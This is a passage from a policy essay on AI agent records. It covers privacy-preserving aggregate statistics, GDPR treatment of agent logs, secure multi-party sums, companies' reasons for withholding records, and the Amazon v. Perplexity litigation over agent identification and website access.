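Simple counts lose much less. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes a system that Google uses for its Recorder app. Phones encrypt transcripts from users who have agreed to share them. A protected part of a server's processor, which Google cannot look inside, decrypts the transcripts only for programs whose code is public. A model sorts them by topic, and Google receives only noisy totals. The published example uses ε = 1 across all of a user's data.

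This kind of hardware has known weaknesses, as Lagzdin and Ramage acknowledge. Google Research's *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* describes a newer design that combines the hardware with cryptography, so that privacy depends less on any single party. A similar design could replace the trusted auditor in Alice's case. Deployers and services would submit encrypted records, a public program would join them and count the tasks that reached model A, and the regulator would receive only the total.

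Researchers can answer some questions without any data about users. Stein used public catalogues and download counts to estimate that tools that let agents change things, for example by editing a file or making a payment, rose from 27% to 65% of tool use in 16 months.

### How data protection law treats agent logs

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to information about people who can be identified, so it would cover many agent logs. Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, says such logs let a company check what an agent did with personal data, but can also become "hyper-surveillance" of the people using the agent.

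The AEPD also warns that when a company uses one agent system for several kinds of work, the logs of the shared model can bring together personal data from all of them. The risk is greater if an outside supplier runs the model. The components that many agents depend on may therefore also accumulate the most personal data. Calls to outside tools can disclose personal data too, perhaps without the user or the company noticing.

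People's rights to see, correct and erase their personal data apply to these logs, so companies have to plan for such requests. Correction and erasure are difficult in an append-only log because existing entries can't be changed or deleted. If the company stores the content elsewhere and keeps only a hash in the log, it can erase the content, but the hash might still count as personal data if somebody could connect it to a person.

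Replacing names with codes does not necessarily take a log outside the law. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy authorities, issued draft guidance on this in July 2026. Under the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), the same data can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another. Suppose the booking agency replaces its customers' names with codes and keeps the key:

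- If it sends the traces to a monitoring company that works on its instructions, they are personal data for both companies.
- If it sends them to independent researchers who have no realistic way to identify anyone, they may be anonymous for the researchers. The agency may still have to tell customers, when it collects their data, who will receive it.

Under the guidelines, data is anonymous if nobody can isolate one person's record, link it to other information about that person, or infer something specific about them. Data that fails any of these three tests needs further analysis. Detailed traces would often fail the first test, since few people's agents make the same calls at the same times. Monthly totals for large groups would probably pass.

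These rules could still change. The EDPB took comments on its draft until 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026). In July, the law firm SKW Schwarz (2026) reported that the EU was also discussing GDPR changes involving the definition of personal data.

### Surveillance and lawful investigation

Chan and colleagues fear that governments or deployers could use agent records for excessive surveillance. They suggest that users or their representatives could control the data through a trust. They also propose limiting access in two ways:

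- **Granularity** is the amount of detail. Records can be totals, individual records without names, or records that identify people.
- **Quantity** is the number of records. Somebody could have access to all of them, to those that match an approved search, or to particular ones that they request for a compelling reason.

Each party would get the least access that its legitimate purpose requires. The table shows how this might work for agents.

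| Purpose | Granularity | Quantity |
|---|---|---|
| A regulator measures exposure to a model | Totals | Results of approved searches |
| A researcher studies what agents do when a tool fails | Records without names | Records that match an approved search |
| An investigator looks for the person behind a fraud | Records that identify people | Particular records, on request |

Chan and colleagues suggest that an independent adjudicator might have to approve an investigator's request. They accept that some regulators need broader access to identifiable records. The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission, for example, collects personal information on traders above a certain size to add up their positions across accounts and brokers.

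There is a strong case for allowing some investigations, because the authorities need a way to find people who use agents to commit serious crimes. Linked records can also expose abuse that no single record would show. *Clio* describes a case in which many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but further investigation showed that the accounts were working together, and Anthropic removed them.

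To find such accounts, Anthropic runs Clio without the minimum group sizes or the final privacy check, and can link the results to individual accounts. Only a small number of authorised staff can see these results. The privacy of Clio's research results therefore depends partly on settings that Anthropic could change, or that a government could order it to change. Google's system for Recorder offers firmer protection because even a question designed to single out one user would produce only noisy totals, but this would also make it useless for tracing a criminal.

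Different bodies could therefore hold the two kinds of access. The regulator that measures dependence on model A could receive only totals and have no power to request Alice's records. Investigators would have to justify each request to a court.

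## Why might companies refuse to share their records?

Suppose a regulator asks the booking agency for a monthly list of the models and tools its agents use, including how many tasks rely on each one and any fallback available. The list would contain no passenger names, but the agency might still refuse. It might not want the list published, because competitors would read it. It might also not want to keep the list at all, because somebody could steal it or demand it in a lawsuit. A promise of confidentiality would help keep the list from competitors, but it would do much less to protect it from theft or a demand in a lawsuit.

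### Suppliers, volumes and product design

Chan and colleagues point out that business customers have to protect their intellectual property when a deployer stores what they type. Counts alone can also reveal secrets, since a competitor could use the agency's list to estimate its monthly sales. A new entry could reveal an unreleased product, as it could in a public agent log, and the mix of models would give clues about how the agent works. The fallbacks column may be the most sensitive, because a fare-search company could raise its price if it learned that the agency had no alternative.

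All these harms come from competitors and suppliers reading the list. EU banks already tell their supervisors who their technology suppliers are and how easily they could replace each one, and companies that trade derivatives report their trading partners to regulators. The agency could also withhold much of its product design, since a study of shared dependence needs the name of a model but not the prompts or the order of the steps.

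### Contracts that promise no logging

The no-logging offers that Chan and colleagues described in 2024 had limits. Google's no-logging service kept logs for 72 hours, and some cloud companies still checked for abuse in real time.

A deployer with such a contract may have no transcripts to hand over. But if it charges by the token, it has to count the tokens each customer uses on each model. Those counts don't reliably indicate the number of tasks, but they show who relies on a model and roughly how heavily. If the contract forbids the deployer from sharing them, the customer could report its own use, or a law could require the deployer to report. The objection is much stronger in a refund dispute, where an investigator needs the conversation itself.

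### The cost of storage

Chan and colleagues acknowledge that detailed logs cost deployers more and take more expertise to analyse. Some harms appear late, so companies may also have to keep logs long after the agents have stopped running.

The cost of keeping records depends heavily on whether a company stores content such as prompts. If each of the agency's 100,000 daily spans takes up one kilobyte, a year of them would come to about 37 gigabytes. Storing that would cost less than a dollar a month, assuming a price of $0.02 per gigabyte. If the agency also stores every prompt, and its agent resends a long history at each step, each of the 20,000 daily bookings might produce 20 megabytes. A year of those would take up 146 terabytes and cost about $2,900 a month. Monitoring products usually charge more than this because they make the data searchable, and engineers' time could easily cost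 even more.

A company that only has to report monthly totals to a regulator can avoid most of this by counting its calls and then deleting the spans. It would still have to pay someone to set up the counting, which would be a bigger burden for a small firm.

### Records as evidence in court

Flanagan considers liability perhaps the most compelling reason to identify agents. If an agent overspends or reveals confidential information, records can help show who should pay. This gives the company that would have to pay a reason not to keep records.

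A dispute over a shopping agent made by Perplexity, an AI company, shows how companies can come under legal pressure over their records. Amazon objected to the agent, and Kaba (2025) wrote to Perplexity on Amazon's behalf in *Demand to Cease and Desist*, telling it to preserve every document related to Amazon or the agent. In March 2026 a judge ordered Perplexity to destroy all the Amazon data its agents had obtained, according to the law firm Jones Day (2026), though an appeals court suspended the order. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that in September Amazon accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted.

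Records can also clear a company of blame. In the flight booking, the audit records would show that the agency dropped the economy-class limit, so the company behind the user's agent would have good reason to keep its own records. Those records would hurt the agency. Monthly totals would be less risky for it because they don't cover individual tickets, although a lawyer could use them to argue that the agency knew it had no fallback. Lawmakers could bar private lawsuits from using reports filed with a supervisor, while leaving a company's ordinary records as open to the courts as they are now. That would make reporting less risky for companies without making it harder for customers to sue.

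### A central map as a target

Attackers who stole a central dependency graph would know which component to attack. The largest model companies are already well known, so the graph would mostly help attackers find obscure tools with many users.

The best reply is that these tools are already in danger, and their operators may not know how many agents rely on them. Attackers can use public download counts to look for popular tools. A supervisor could use the graph to warn the operators privately. The supervisor could also limit the damage from a theft by replacing companies' names with codes, storing the key elsewhere and keeping only recent months of data. Someone who stole the graph might still work out some of the names, since a component with an unusual number of callers is easy to guess.

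### A total that reveals no company's figure

Companies could also calculate an industry total without showing anyone their own numbers. Emmanuel Abbe, Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo proposed this for finance in *Privacy-Preserving Methods for Sharing Financial Risk Exposures* (2012). Financial firms protect their methods through secrecy, which can hide dangerous exposures from regulators. The proposal uses secure multi-party computation, a kind of cryptography that lets several parties calculate a result together without revealing their inputs to anyone.

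Suppose three booking agencies, P, Q and R, want to know how many of their daily tasks rely on model A. The true figures are 12,000, 5,000 and 3,000. All the arithmetic wraps around at 100,000, like a clock that returns to zero, so 101,154 becomes 1,154. A simple version works like this:

1. Each pair of agencies secretly agrees on a random number from 0 to 99,999, called a mask. P and Q choose 61,804, P and R choose 27,350, and Q and R choose 90,117.
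2. In each pair, one agency adds the mask to its figure and the other subtracts it.
3. Each agency publishes only the result.
4. Anybody can add up the three results. The masks cancel out, because each one appears once with a plus and once with a minus.

| Agency | Secret figure | Masks | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 12,000 | + 61,804 + 27,350 | 1,154 |
| Q | 5,000 | − 61,804 + 90,117 | 33,313 |
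| R | 3,000 | − 27,350 − 90,117 | 85,533 |

The results add up to 120,000, which wraps around to 20,000, the correct total. Because of the wrapping, each published number is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 99,999, whatever the secret figure is. R, for example, has the fewest tasks but published the largest number. The method works as long as the true total is below 100,000.

The total still reveals some information. Q can subtract its own 5,000 and learn that P and R have 15,000 tasks between them. If Q and R compare figures, they can work out P's. With a hundred agencies, the other 99 would all have to combine their figures to work out one agency's.

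Publishing more statistics can leak more. Abbe, Khandani and Lo also suggest calculating concentration indexes, which show whether a few firms account for most of an exposure. One common index uses the sum of the squared figures. If the three agencies published that sum too, Q would know that the other two figures add up to 15,000 and their squares to 153 million, so the figures must be 12,000 and 3,000.

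The method can't detect false inputs. If P entered 2,000 instead of 12,000, the calculation would run without error and give a total of 10,000. An agency could also make an honest mistake, such as counting calls instead of tasks. As a partial remedy, each agency could publish a hash of its figure combined with a long random number before the calculation. An inspector could later ask P for both numbers, check them against the hash and compare the figure with P's traces, though this would reveal the figure to the inspector.

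This simple version also fails if an agency drops out halfway, because its masks no longer cancel. Without R, the other two results add up to a meaningless 34,467. More elaborate versions can recover from a dropout.

For AI agents, a bigger problem is that companies can enter only what they know. In the six-company example, companies 4 and 5 would enter zero for model A because they reach it only through the search tool. The search tool's provider could enter its 2,000 requests, which would make the total correct in this example. But if company 1 also used the search tool, the total would count some of its tasks twice. A regulator that received only the total also wouldn't know which companies to warn if model A failed.

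### Reports to a supervisor

A supervisor that receives reports that name the companies can compare a company's figures with its suppliers' and contact the companies at risk. It could do much more with these reports than with a secure sum, but companies would have to trust it to keep the reports confidential. Secure sums seem most useful where that trust is missing, for example between companies in countries whose regulators cannot share data, or in a voluntary scheme among competitors.

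The supervisor could publish only totals to which enough companies contributed. It would have to withhold the total for a tool that only two or three agencies used, even though researchers might want to know about such obscure tools.

Small firms could be exempt from sharing their records. Suppose 50 large companies together run 900,000 agent tasks a day and 950 small ones together run 100,000. Exempting the small ones would spare 95% of companies and leave out only 10% of tasks. If 40% of the large companies' tasks and 70% of the small ones' relied on model A, the measured share of tasks relying on it would be 40% instead of the true 43%.

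A threshold based on revenue or staff would exempt a tool provider with five employees, even if it ran no agents itself but answered calls from half the market. The links from its tool to the models behind it would then go unrecorded. A better threshold would count the tasks that rely on a company as well as the tasks it runs.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

Some developers object that identification gives too much power to whoever receives the identifier. Websites that admit only approved agents can decide which agents get to compete.

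The best-known dispute about this concerns Comet, Perplexity's web browser, which has an optional assistant that can shop for the user. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the assistant sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions for navigating the site. The servers never contact Amazon directly.

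Amazon wants Perplexity to stop presenting Comet as Google's Chrome browser, to identify the agent, and to respect Amazon's decisions about agents in its store. Kaba says that within 24 hours of Amazon blocking Comet in August 2025, Perplexity released a version that got around the block. The letter argues that attackers could hijack the agent and steal customers' data, and that the agent may miss the best price or the option to add a product to an existing delivery.

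According to Jones Day, Perplexity responded that Amazon was trying to suppress a rival product that undermines its advertising and upselling. Amazon has a lot to lose, because an agent can ignore sponsored products. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon's advertising revenue was $68 billion in 2025, or about 10% of its total revenue.

Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, a blog post by a former Mozilla employee, defends users' right to choose their own software. It notes that Vivaldi and Brave, two browsers built on the same open-source code as Chrome, often present themselves as Chrome too, because some websites disable features for browsers they don't recognise. It also warns that a website could use Amazon's reasoning against ad blockers by banning them in its terms and then suing the maker of a browser with one built in.

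On 9 March 2026 a district judge barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon's systems, finding strong evidence that Perplexity had broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US law against unauthorised access to computers. The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals suspended the ban, then overturned it on 4 August, holding that Perplexity's assistant is a tool and that the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers. EFF, a digital rights group that had filed a brief in the case, welcomed the decision and said that large companies too often use this law to bully newcomers.

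The ruling covers only the meaning of "access" in this case, according to McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), and the court noted that Amazon can still set terms of service for its users. Eric Goldman, who runs the blog that published McCarthy's article, worries that such terms could leave ordinary people legally exposed if they don't check every site's rules before using an agent. On 10 September the court left its decision in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). That appears to be the latest ruling as of early December.

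Amazon has since turned to contract law. On 21 September it filed an amended complaint against Perplexity. The day before, Amazon had begun blocking Muse, an agent from Meta. Constantin reports that Meta had refused to remove Amazon from Muse. Amazon says that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' credentials, while Meta says the agent cannot see passwords. Amazon compares such agents to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part.

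So far, the appeals court has not required agents to identify themselves or Amazon to admit them. Amazon wants agents to identify themselves but also claims the right to refuse them, which gives a developer that expects a refusal good reason to hide its agent. A law could require agents to identify themselves but let large sites refuse them only for stated reasons, such as fraud or overload. Amazon would presumably object to losing control over its own store.

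A study of shared dependence could avoid the dispute between Perplexity and Amazon. Perplexity could count its agent's purchases at each store and report the totals to a regulator, without telling Amazon which customers had used an agent.

### Who would approve the agents?

A network company that filters traffic for thousands of websites could shut agents out of all of them at once, whereas Amazon can shut agents out of only its own sites. Any operator with a web domain can sign its agents' requests under Web Bot Auth, so the power to exclude agents lies with whoever decides which keys websites accept by default. Large deployers would probably be on every list of accepted keys from the beginning, while a new developer might have to persuade a network company before it could reach any customers. The company that keeps the list could also have a conflict of interest if it sells agents of its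 own.

Educated Guesswork argues that Web Environment Integrity, a proposal to let websites check the software on a visitor's machine, would let sites stop people from running the software they choose. Web Bot Auth is less intrusive because it does not inspect the machine. But if sites rejected every unsigned request, people still couldn't use unapproved agents on them.

Websites need a way to keep out fraudsters and floods of requests, and a small shop cannot assess thousands of operators by itself. A default list is sensible if the shop can override it. Network companies could make their lists fairer by publishing the criteria, giving reasons for refusals and accepting approvals from several independent bodies. Chrome requires each certificate to have timestamps from at least two log operators, which is a useful precedent because it prevents any one operator from becoming indispensable.

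Chan and colleagues suggest free certification for self-hosted agents, but only some of the checks would be cheap to provide. Let's Encrypt can give away website certificates because software can automatically check that an applicant controls a domain. The same check would work cheaply for an agent's operator. Checking that the agent resists hidden instructions or keeps accurate logs would take skilled people, who would have to repeat the work whenever the model changed.

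Free certificates would therefore help small developers identify themselves, but might not be enough for websites that demand proof of security. A shop could also still refuse an agent that has a certificate. Meta could afford any certificate on the market, but none would address one of Amazon's objections to Muse, which is that it bypasses the personalised parts of the store.
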